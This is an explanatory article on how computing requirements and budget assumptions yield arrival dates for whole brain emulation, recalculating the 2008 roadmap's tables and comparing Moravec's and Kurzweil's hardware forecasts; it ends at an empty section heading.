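# How spending assumptions turn the computing needs of brain emulation into arrival dates

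## How a computing requirement and a budget give a date

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for building a one-to-one computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. A laboratory would scan the brain's structure, turn the scan into software, and run it on a large enough computer. Forecasters often estimate how much computing the model needs, assume a budget, and work out the first year in which that budget will buy the hardware.

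Later work starts from the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), known as the roadmap. The report followed a May 2007 workshop in Oxford of specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind those results, at some chosen level of description. Brains are noisy and possibly chaotic, so an emulation need not match the original from moment to moment. It need only stay within the range of behaviour that the original might have shown under the same noise.

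Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate this distinction with a diary in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none. To do that, it needs a working copy of the brain's machinery, which takes a lot of computing.

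### Processing power, memory and the level of detail

Engineers usually measure processing power in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines these operations as additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on pairs of numbers stored in a format akin to scientific notation. Memory is the amount of data the machine can hold ready for use, measured here in terabytes (trillions of bytes). An emulation needs memory to hold the current state of every part of the brain it tracks, and processing power to update those states many times per simulated second.

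How much of either it needs depends on what counts as a part. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. It runs from abstract modules of thought at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. An informal poll of the participants pointed to levels 4 to 6, and the roadmap concentrates on those.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Processing (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) |
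|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5, electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6, metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 |

These figures come from simple multiplication. At level 5 the brain has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, which makes 10²² FLOPS. Storing ten one-byte variables per compartment takes 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10,000 terabytes. At level 4 there are 10¹⁵ connections, each needing ten operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which makes 10¹⁹ FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom print 10¹⁸, a tenth of that, and base their dates on the printed figure. They call all the inputs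 order-of-magnitude estimates (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and "quite debatable".

Going from level 4 to level 5 adds only a quarter to the memory required but multiplies the processing required by 10,000, mostly because the model must do far more arithmetic on each part and do it more often.

Nobody knows which row is the right one. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain but that level 6 or finer was probably necessary. Two participants suspected that early emulations might need level 8 or 9. The approach also assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some size, fine detail stops affecting what happens at larger sizes. For example, one can emulate a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits. If the brain has no such cut-off, emulation is infeasible at any budget. The question was still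 open seventeen years later, when Zanichelli and colleagues called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason.

### From a requirement to a year

Calculating a date from a requirement takes two more quantities. Price-performance is the processing power or memory that one dollar buys. Decade time is the number of years in which price-performance grows tenfold. Writers on computing more often quote a doubling time, and multiplying that by 3.32 gives the decade time.

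Suppose that a dollar buys p₀ FLOPS in a starting year t₀, and that price-performance has a decade time of D years. In a later year t the same dollar buys

p₀ × 10^((t − t₀) / D)

FLOPS. A budget of B dollars buys B times as much. Setting that total equal to the requirement C and solving for the year gives

**T = t₀ + D × log₁₀( C / (p₀ × B) )**

where T is the year in which the budget first covers the requirement. The fraction is the shortfall, meaning the number of times too small the machine would be if the project bought it in the starting year. Its logarithm counts the tenfold improvements still to come, and each of those takes D years. When the fraction is below one the logarithm is negative, and the budget was already sufficient before t₀. C here is the requirement for running in real time, with one simulated second per second of clock time; a slower run needs less.

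For example, suppose a dollar buys 10⁹ FLOPS in 2020, the decade time is 5 years, the emulation needs 10²⁰ FLOPS, and the project has one million dollars.

1. In 2020 the money buys 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁵ FLOPS.
2. The shortfall is 10²⁰ / 10¹⁵ = 10⁵, or five tenfold improvements.
3. Five improvements at 5 years each take 25 years, so the date is 2045.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, credits the philosopher Toby Ord, a participant in the 2007 workshop, with suggesting this intersection method. The name comes from a graph in which the computing power that the budget buys rises year by year and the requirement is a flat line. The date is the point where the two lines cross.

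### What a larger budget does to the date

If the invented project has a billion dollars instead of a million, the shortfall in 2020 drops to a factor of 10², and the date moves from 2045 to 2030. If emulating the brain takes a thousand times more computing power, or 10²³ FLOPS, the million-dollar date becomes 2060 and the billion-dollar date becomes 2045, still 15 years apart.

This holds in general. The logarithm of C / (p₀ × B) is log₁₀ C − log₁₀ p₀ − log₁₀ B, so when one subtracts the date for a large budget B₂ from the date for a small budget B₁, the requirement, the starting price-performance and the starting year all cancel. What remains is

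**years gained = D × log₁₀( B₂ / B₁ )**

whatever the level of detail. Two people who disagree completely about how much computing a brain needs can therefore still agree on how many years a bigger budget saves.

Each tenfold increase in the budget brings the date forward by one decade time, the number of years computing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold. Raising the budget from $1,000 to $10,000 therefore moves the date as much as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion, although the first increase is $9,000 and the second is $900 million.

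The other consequence is that money buys more years when hardware improves slowly. Spending more is a substitute for waiting, and if a tenfold improvement takes a long time to arrive, paying for it at once saves a long wait. A thousandfold increase in the budget is worth three decade times:

- 11.1 years at a decade time of 3.7 years, the roadmap's estimate from supercomputers;
- 19.2 years at 6.4 years, its estimate from ordinary commodity computers;
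- 24 years at 8 years, close to the record of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that now do most large-scale numerical work.

Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same rule without stating it as a formula. They say in a note under their table of dates for a million-dollar project to subtract 11.1 or 19.1 years for a billion-dollar project. The 19.1 differs from 19.2 only because of rounding.

The value of D therefore matters a good deal, and it varies with the hardware and the period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, fitted a line through 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar grew tenfold in 8.17 years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, looked only at Nvidia's datacenter models from 2007 to 2025. Their growth rates work out to a decade time of about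 8.5 years for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers and 6.7 years for less precise 16-bit arithmetic. The newest figure, also from Epoch AI, weights AI chips by what buyers spent on them from 2023 to 2025. It shows growth of 49% a year after inflation, a decade time of about 5.8 years. That series covers only twelve quarters, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling per year as a new generation of chips took over. On these figures, a tenfold larger budget brings the date forward by about six to eight and a half years.

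The date also depends on the starting price, p₀. Among machines on sale around the time of the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom list a small cluster called Microwulf at $48 per billion FLOPS and a Sun mainframe at more than $496. Using the Sun price as p₀ instead of the Microwulf price delays the date by a full decade time (the time it takes the price of computing to fall tenfold), even if the budget stays the same.

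The rule makes two simplifications. It assumes that a thousand times the money buys a thousand times the computing, although a very large machine also needs a network to connect its processors, and a very large order may earn a discount. It also assumes that the exponential trend never ends. Sandberg instead fitted curves that eventually level off, since physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. In 20% of his simulated futures, the curve never reached the requirement. If the curve levels off near the requirement, a larger budget can make more difference than the rule predicts, because it can make it possible to meet a requirement that would otherwise never be met.

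### Memory has its own date

The formula also works with bytes in place of FLOPS, so each budget gives two dates, one for processing and one for memory. The project has to wait for the later one.

In the 2008 roadmap, processing was nearly always the last requirement to be met. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, and emulation needed only modest amounts of it. For a level 5 emulation on a budget of a million dollars, the roadmap estimates that memory would be sufficient by 2019 and processing by 2033 or 2068. Sandberg left memory out of his 2014 model because projects would very likely meet the storage requirement many years before the processing requirement.

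That is no longer safe to assume. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory per dollar on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs grew by only 9.0% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about 27 years. This figure divides memory by the price of the whole device, so it partly reflects spending on faster arithmetic, and memory chips bought separately may not follow the same trend. But a processor takes longer to reach memory on a separate board, and an emulation has to access most of its data at every update. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory capacity and the bandwidth of the links between chips, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains. They report that processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory about 540-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024.

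Suppose the invented project also needs 10,000 terabytes of memory, and that a dollar bought a billion bytes in 2020. A million dollars would then have bought a tenth of the memory needed. With a decade time of 5 years for memory, the project can afford enough in 2025 but still has to wait until 2045 for processing. With a decade time of 27 years, it can't afford enough memory until 2047, so memory sets the date.

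If the budget in that second case rises to ten million dollars, memory is affordable immediately, in 2020, and processing in 2040. The project's date moves 7 years earlier, although the rule gives 5 years for processing and 27 for memory. These figures differ because the rule applies to each resource separately, and a larger budget can change which one delays the project.

### Affordable hardware and a working emulation

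The formula gives the earliest year in which the stated budget pays for a sufficiently powerful computer. The budget covers only that computer, not scanning a brain, processing the images, or fitting the model to experimental data. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the computing needed for fitting varies too much for a reliable general estimate. The requirement also leaves out the simulated body and surroundings, but this matters little. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses needs several hundred trillion FLOPS, less than a thousandth of the level 4 figure.

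In Sandberg's model, a working emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met: affordable hardware, a technology that can scan a whole human brain at the necessary resolution, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Across his 100,000 simulated futures, hardware came last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. He warns that these percentages depend heavily on the model, and the neuroscience part is largely his own guess about how long an open-ended research problem might take.

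The other two conditions seemed far from met in 2025, so a project that could afford the computer would not yet have a human brain model to run on it. Researchers had reconstructed about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the resolution of single connections, and had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in it. No one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with every spike resolved. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the longer report, identifies the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

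## The dates in the 2008 roadmap, recomputed

Sandberg and Bostrom published their arrival dates in two tables, one for memory and one for processing. The processing table has two columns of years, a commodity estimate based on the 6.4-year decade time of ordinary computers and a supercomputer estimate based on the 3.7-year decade time of the largest machines. Sandberg and Bostrom call the supercomputer figures optimistic and the commodity figures more cautious, and use the pair as a range. They label all the years with a budget of $1 million.

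| Level of detail | Memory | Processing, commodity estimate | Processing, supercomputer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neural network | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 |

An appendix on computing trends gives the formulas for processing, so the dates can be recalculated. The commodity years come out exactly as printed, and the memory years all fit a single starting price. The supercomputer years do not match their labeled budget of $1 million. They are the years in which $100 million would buy the hardware, and the dates for $1 million should be about 7.4 years later. Sandberg and Bostrom do not appear to have published a correction, so the later dates come only from this recalculation using their formulas.

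### The commodity estimate

The commodity formula starts from John McCallum's dataset on the price and speed of computers. The dataset gives speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) because more machines have MIPS ratings than FLOPS ratings. After converting prices to 2007 dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted an exponential curve and found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. In 2007 a dollar bought about 1 MIPS.

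Brain models mostly do floating-point arithmetic, so the next step was to convert MIPS into FLOPS. Among machines with both ratings, FLOPS grew slightly more slowly, roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.88. A tenfold gain in MIPS therefore brings only a 7.6-fold gain in FLOPS, and a full tenfold gain in FLOPS takes 5.6 / 0.88 = 6.4 years. The conversion also puts the starting price-performance at 2.33 million FLOPS (MFLOPS) per dollar. Grace (2015), who was tracking hardware prices for the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the roadmap labels the result of this conversion as FLOPS where the accompanying graph shows MFLOPS. The final formula has the right unit:

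**MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) / 5.6)**

For level 5 and a budget of $1 million, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Level 5 needs 10²² FLOPS, or 10¹⁶ MFLOPS. With a million dollars to spend, each dollar has to buy 10¹⁰ MFLOPS.
2. In 2007 a dollar bought 2.33 MFLOPS, so the shortfall is 10¹⁰ / 2.33, or 4.3 billion. Its logarithm is 9.63, meaning that 9.63 tenfold improvements are still to come.
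3. At 6.36 years each, these take 61.3 years, which gives 2068.3.

The formula gives 2042.8 for level 4, which needs 5.63 tenfold improvements, and 2087.4 for level 6, which needs 12.63. Sandberg and Bostrom drop the fraction instead of rounding, so 2042.8 becomes 2042. The formula then reproduces all eight years in the column, from 2023 for level 3 to 2201 for level 10.

Other figures in the same appendix would change these dates considerably. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted separate 20-year stretches of the data and got decade times for MIPS from 3.5 to 8.7 years, which they give as the 95% range for the formula. Level 5 could then arrive anywhere from 2045 to 2102. They also measured floating-point price-performance directly, using results from Linpack, a standard test in which computers solve large systems of equations. This gave a decade time of 7.7 years, with a confidence interval of 6.5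 to 9.2, so the formula's 6.4 years is slightly faster than the direct evidence supports. At 7.7 years, level 5 arrives in 2081.

The conversion from MIPS is imprecise. The ratio between the two ratings varied by at least a factor of 100 from machine to machine, and at one point Sandberg and Bostrom suggest 0.8 as a safer exponent than 0.88. Their formula with the 0.8 exponent puts level 5 in 2082, but the printed column does not use it.

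### The memory dates

Sandberg and Bostrom give a decade time of 4.8 years for memory, but no starting price. That price can be worked out from the printed years. Each year is printed with its fraction dropped, so it fits a range of 2007 prices. The ranges for the seven rows from level 4 to level 10 overlap only between 23.2 and 23.7 million bytes per dollar.

For level 5, a million dollars has to buy 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10¹⁰ bytes per dollar. If a dollar bought 23.5 million bytes in 2007, that requires a 426-fold improvement, or 2.63 tenfold improvements. At 4.8 years each, these take 12.6 years, so level 5 arrives in 2019.6. Level 4 needs a fifth less memory and arrives about half a year sooner, while level 6 arrives in 2029.2.

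In the published tables, a level 4 emulation seems to get enough memory and enough processing power in the same year, 2019, if one uses the supercomputer estimate. The match is a coincidence, because the memory date is for a budget of $1 million and the processing date is for a budget of $100 million.

### The supercomputer estimate

Supercomputer prices are harder to find than those of ordinary machines, because manufacturers and laboratories don't usually list them. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore set their starting price by a single machine. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, was the fastest computer in the world in June 2008. It ran at 1.026 petaflops (1.026 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS) and cost about $100 million. Dividing one by the other gives 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar. For the growth rate they used the Top500, a regularly updated list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers,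 whose speeds had grown tenfold every 3.7 years since 1993. The formula is

**MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)**

For level 5 and $1 million:

1. Each dollar again has to buy 10¹⁰ MFLOPS.
2. The shortfall in 2008 is 10¹⁰ / 10.26, or about 975 million, which is 8.99 tenfold improvements.
3. At 3.7 years each, these take 33.3 years, which gives 2041.3.

With a budget of $100 million, each dollar has to buy only 10⁸ MFLOPS. That reduces the number of tenfold improvements needed to 6.99, which take 25.9 years. The resulting date is 2033.9, or 2033 without the fraction, which matches the table. The other rows follow the same pattern. The decimals below are only for checking the match, since the inputs are much less precise.

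| Level of detail | Processing (FLOPS) | Year in the roadmap | Formula at $100 million | Formula at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2007.96 | 2015.36 |
| 4 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2019.06 | 2026.46 |
| 5 | 10²² | 2033 | 2033.86 | 2041.26 |
| 6 | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2044.96 | 2052.36 |
| 7 | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2048.66 | 2056.06 |
| 8 | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2052.36 | 2059.76 |
| 9 | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2063.46 | 2070.86 |
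| 10 | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2111.56 | 2118.96 |

From level 4 to level 10, every printed year is the $100 million date rounded down to a whole year. The $1 million date is always 7.4 years later, because a budget one hundredth the size requires two more tenfold increases in computing per dollar, and each takes 3.7 years.

The printed years can also be used to work out the speed of the project's computer in 2008, without assuming it was Roadrunner. If the decade time is 3.7 years and fractions of a year are dropped, each printed year limits what that speed could have been. The year 2019 for level 4 allows speeds between 0.57 and 1.06 petaflops, and the year 2044 for level 6 allows speeds between 1.00 and 1.86. Only speeds between 1.00 and 1.06 petaflops fit all seven rows, and Roadrunner's speed is within that range. A million dollars' worth of Roadrunner would have been about 0.01 petaflops, which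 is far below the range.

A footnote to the level 3 row, which covers models that track groups of neurons instead of single ones, supports the same conclusion. To support the year 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom cite Roadrunner, which cost a hundred times the budget at the top of the column. The footnote gives Roadrunner's speed as 1.7 petaflops, but the appendix gives 1.026. The printed years fit the appendix figure. Using 1.7 petaflops would have put level 4 at 2018.

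### Other ways to read the column

The label might still be right if a million dollars bought much more computing than the formula implies. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that supercomputer prices vary by at least a factor of ten at any one time. The lowest price per FLOPS they list is for Microwulf, a small cluster. At the supercomputer growth rate, a $1 million budget reaches level 5 in 2039 if we start from Microwulf's 2007 price, and in 2043 if we start from the Sun mainframe's much higher 2008 price. Neither date is close to 2033, which would require a 2008 price of about $1 per billion FLOPS, compared with about $97 for Roadrunner.

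Custom-built hardware is a better justification for the label. Just before the formula, Sandberg and Bostrom write that it could probably improve price-performance by at least one or two orders of magnitude. An improvement of exactly two orders would give the printed years at $1 million. But the formula still uses 10.26, Roadrunner's figure with no improvement added, and the processing table doesn't mention custom hardware.

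Graphics processors were another candidate. A footnote in the roadmap mentions a debate over whether consumer models already cost as little as $0.20 per billion FLOPS, which would put level 5 in 2031 at $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a possible improvement on their estimates if emulation software can run well on such chips, so they probably had not already counted it.

The appendix also has a formula for the 500th-fastest supercomputer, whose speed takes slightly longer to grow tenfold (3.9 years), but that formula gives 2043 for level 5.

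The simplest explanation is that the column shows when the world's fastest computer would meet each requirement, without taking price into account. Starting with Roadrunner's speed in 2008 and multiplying it by ten every 3.7 years reproduces the printed dates. Extrapolating price-performance for a $100 million budget gives the same dates if the fastest machine always costs $100 million.

That proviso also weakens the formula. The Top500 list records speeds, not prices, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, so the 3.7 years measures how quickly machines got faster. It measures how quickly computing got cheaper only if the price of a top machine stayed the same. If laboratories spent more on each new generation, price-performance grew more slowly than the formula assumes, and even the recalculated dates for $1 million are too early.

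Later machines suggest that this happened. By the formula, 10¹⁸ FLOPS would cost $100 million in early 2019 and $1 million by mid-2026. Supercomputers reached that speed in the 2020s, but Zanichelli and colleagues put their typical cost at $600 million.

### The billion-dollar adjustments

Under each table, Sandberg and Bostrom explain how to get the dates for a "Manhattan project", a government-scale effort with a budget of one billion dollars. They say to subtract 19.1 and 11.1 years from the dates in the two processing columns, and 14.4 years from the memory dates. Each figure is three decade times (3 × 4.8 years for memory).

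Almost the same figures appear in the roadmap's discussion of animals, because dividing the processing requirement by a thousand has the same effect on the date as multiplying the budget by a thousand. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human one. If the requirement shrinks in proportion, a mouse emulation at any given level of detail arrives 19 or 11 years before a human one, depending on the column. The lead is 9.7 or 5.6 years for a cat, with 3% of the human number, and 5.4 or 3.2 years for a macaque, with 14%.

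The adjustment works properly for memory and for the commodity estimate because both start from $1 million. For level 5, it moves the commodity date from 2068 to 2049 and the memory date back to 2005, before the roadmap appeared. The 2005 date is plausible because 10,000 terabytes would have cost about $425 million at the recovered 2007 price.

Subtracting 11.1 years from the supercomputer estimate counts part of the money twice. The printed years are already based on spending $100 million, so raising that to $1 billion is one tenfold increase, which brings the date forward by 3.7 years. At level 5 the date should move from 2033.9 to 2030.2. A reader who follows the note subtracts 11.1 from 2033 and gets 2022, about eight years too early. Most of that error is the 7.4 years that separate $1 million from $100 million, and the rest comes from dropping the fraction in 2033.9. The result is close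 to the date for a $100 billion machine.

The problem is easier to see at level 4, a spiking-network emulation, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS. In 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom were writing, that much computing would have cost about $97 billion at Roadrunner's price. A billion dollars bought about 10¹⁶ FLOPS, or 1% of the requirement. Yet subtracting 11.1 years from 2019 gives late 2007 as the date when a billion dollars could buy the hardware.

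The animal dates have a milder form of the same problem. Moving the printed column 11 years earlier puts a level 5 mouse emulation in 2022, but the formula gives 2030 for a true budget of $1 million.

### The dates with consistent budgets

The following grid applies the two processing formulas to three budgets and drops the fractions, as the roadmap does.

| Level of detail | Commodity, $1 million | Commodity, $100 million | Commodity, $1 billion | Supercomputer, $1 million | Supercomputer, $100 million | Supercomputer, $1 billion |
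|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2042 | 2030 | 2023 | 2026 | 2019 | 2015 |
| 5 | 2068 | 2055 | 2049 | 2041 | 2033 | 2030 |
| 6 | 2087 | 2074 | 2068 | 2052 | 2044 | 2041 |

Memory doesn't delay the project in any of these cases.

The level 4 row uses the printed requirement of 10¹⁸ FLOPS, although the roadmap's inputs multiply to 10¹⁹. With the larger figure, the commodity dates become 2049, 2036 and 2030, and the supercomputer dates become 2030, 2022 and 2019.

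Level 6 on a budget of a billion dollars has the same dates as level 5 on a budget of a million, because it needs a thousand times the processing power and the budget is a thousand times larger.

In the published table, the two level 5 dates are 2068 and 2033, a gap of 35 years. Without rounding the dates, the gap is 34.4 years, of which 27.0 come from the choice of trend in computer improvement and 7.4 from the hidden difference in budget. Because both columns list the same budget, a reader would naturally attribute the whole gap to uncertainty about how fast computers improve. The same 7.4 years are a larger share of the gap at level 4, which is 23.8 years, and a smaller share at level 6, where the gap is 42.4 years.

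Growth rates account for about 24 of the 27 years, because the commodity trend takes 2.7 years longer for each of the nine tenfold improvements. The other three years come from the starting prices. In 2008 the commodity formula gives 3.3 MFLOPS per dollar, about a third of Roadrunner's figure. This is a little odd, because Sandberg and Bostrom also cite work by the economist William Nordhaus in which supercomputers tended to give less performance per dollar than ordinary machines. They say Roadrunner seemed to break with earlier trends, and suggest that very large systems might be improving faster because they use more and more processors in parallel.

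A larger budget narrows the gap between the dates the two trends give. At level 5, the dates are 27 years apart for $1 million, 22 for $100 million and 19 for $1 billion. A project that can spend more at the start has to wait for fewer tenfold improvements, so how long each one takes matters less.

The roadmap's main conclusion about hardware was that, if level 5 is detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century. With the label corrected, this still holds on the supercomputer trend, where the latest level 5 date is 2041. On the commodity trend, it holds only with a billion dollars, and then only narrowly. The correction affects level 6 more, moving its million-dollar date on the supercomputer trend from 2044 to 2052.

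### How later writers used the dates

Sotala (2012) repeats the supercomputer years with their million-dollar label. His paper, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, discusses how minds running on computers might outperform humans and gives 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS as the likely requirement for running an emulation in real time. He reports Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that this much computing power would be on sale for a million dollars between about 2019 and 2044. The formula gives 2026 to 2052 for that price, and the earlier dates require a budget a hundred times larger. Sotala also leaves out the commodity estimate of 2042 to 2087, so his readers see only the optimistic end of the roadmap's range.

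Grace quotes both ranges, again as what a project with $1 million could buy. She also made her own projection from 2015 hardware prices, assuming they would fall tenfold about every four years. She asked when an emulation would cost no more to run than a human worker paid $100 an hour, and her figures give 2027, 2043 and 2055 for levels 4, 5 and 6. She judged this basically in line with the roadmap.

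Her dates are eight to eleven years later than the printed supercomputer years, but only one to three years later than the recalculated ones. The comparison is rough because the budgets differ somewhat. At $100 an hour, three years of continuous use comes to about $2.6 million. Cutting that to $1 million would make her dates a little under two years later, which is still closer to the recalculated years than to the printed ones.

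The mismatch did not affect Sandberg's 2014 simulation, because he took the processing requirements from the roadmap's table but not the years. He instead fitted new curves to a different set of price data and gave each simulated project its own budget of between $1 million and $1 billion.

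## The thousand-dollar and million-dollar machine

A forecast for a $1,000 computer gives the year when a household could afford the hardware for an emulation, while a forecast for a $1 million computer gives the year when a business could. Both sums are guesses about who will want such a machine and what it will be worth to them. The roadmap used $1 million, but the best-known earlier forecasts were about personal computers.

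### Moravec's shrinking budget

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls estimating in 1974 that the brain performs about 10¹² operations per second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match this in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by wiring together a million single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for such a project. He then assumed a supercomputer of the kind that weapons laboratories used, which he expected in about twenty years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he turned to much cheaper machines.

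His book *Mind Children* (1988) raised the requirement to 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec expected a supercomputer costing $10 million to reach that level before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. (In 2004 Moravec remembered the smaller budget as $10,000, but the book has $1,000.)

Ten years later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised the requirement again, to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach this before 2030. The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of the target, so their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. Humanlike machines would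 make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000."

Between 1974 and 1998, Moravec's predicted date moved from about 1984 to the 2020s. Over that time, his estimate of the computing required grew a hundredfold, while the budget he assumed shrank more than a millionfold. Assuming a buyer with less money therefore delayed the date far more than the change in his view of the brain did.

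### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also had a personal computer in mind. His 1999 book, as quoted in Future and Cosmos' critical blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), forecast that by 2019 a $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would roughly match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, this calculation rate assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection.

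The forecast failed by a wide margin. Future and Cosmos put the budget at about $6,000 in 2019 money and compared it with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and reached about 11 trillion FLOPS, less than a thousandth of the target. Graphics cards would have provided more computing power per dollar than a workstation, but they too would have fallen short by a factor of hundreds.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a slightly lower requirement of 10¹⁶. He expected supercomputers to reach it in the early 2010s and a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020. His chart of computing trends showed the $1,000 computer reaching it in 2025, but he arrived at the earlier date by assuming that people would use specialised chips and borrow idle time from other computers on the internet.

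| Forecast | Operations per second | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Tens of millions of dollars | About 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | Before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 (1999 dollars) | 2019 |
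| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | A leading supercomputer | Early 2010s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2020 |

### Matching what a brain does

These requirements are far below the roadmap's 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS, mainly because Moravec and Kurzweil were estimating when a computer could do the brain's useful work by any suitable method. An emulation, however, has to reproduce the workings of one particular brain.

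Moravec estimates the brain's computing needs by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

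Sandberg questioned Moravec's figure in 1998, ten years before the roadmap, in comments published with Moravec's replies. He doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, was a good guide to the rest of the brain. He instead counted signals between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec replied that counting signals measures activity rather than useful results, since a differently organised machine might get the same results with much less activity. That may justify his figure for a robot, but it does not justify it for an emulation, which has to copy the brain's own organisation.

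In *SingularityisNear Appendix*, an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimates that simulating the function of every brain region takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection takes about 10¹⁹. The larger number assumes 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per signal. His 2020 date is for the coarser simulation of brain regions, but he thought that uploading a particular person might require the finer one.

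AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil calling computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, with both hardware and software ready by the end of the 2020s.

### The same dates at a million dollars

Moravec's 1988 forecast gives an arrival date of 2010 for a $10 million machine and 2030 for a $1,000 machine. The price falls by a factor of 10,000 over those 20 years, which implies that computing per dollar grows tenfold every five years. At that rate, a $1 million machine would arrive in 2015, five years after the $10 million one.

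Hardware easily met that date. Grace estimated in 2015 that a billion FLOPS cost about $3, so 10¹³ FLOPS cost about $30,000. Even the 1998 requirement, which she converts to 3 × 10¹³ FLOPS, cost only about $90,000.

Kurzweil assumed faster progress. He wrote that underestimating the requirement by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecasts by only about eight years, or 2.7 years for each tenfold improvement. His chart gives 2025 for a thousand-dollar computer. Subtracting eight years gives 2017 for a million-dollar one, and subtracting another 5.3 gives late 2011 or early 2012 for a $100 million one, which fits his expectation for supercomputers. But at Grace's price, 10¹⁶ FLOPS still cost $30 million in 2015, so the 2017 date for a million-dollar computer was already out of reach.

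Kurzweil's two requirements also differ by a factor of a thousand, so on his chart a million dollars would buy the neuron-by-neuron simulation in 2025, the same year a thousand dollars would buy the functional one.

### What a million dollars stands for

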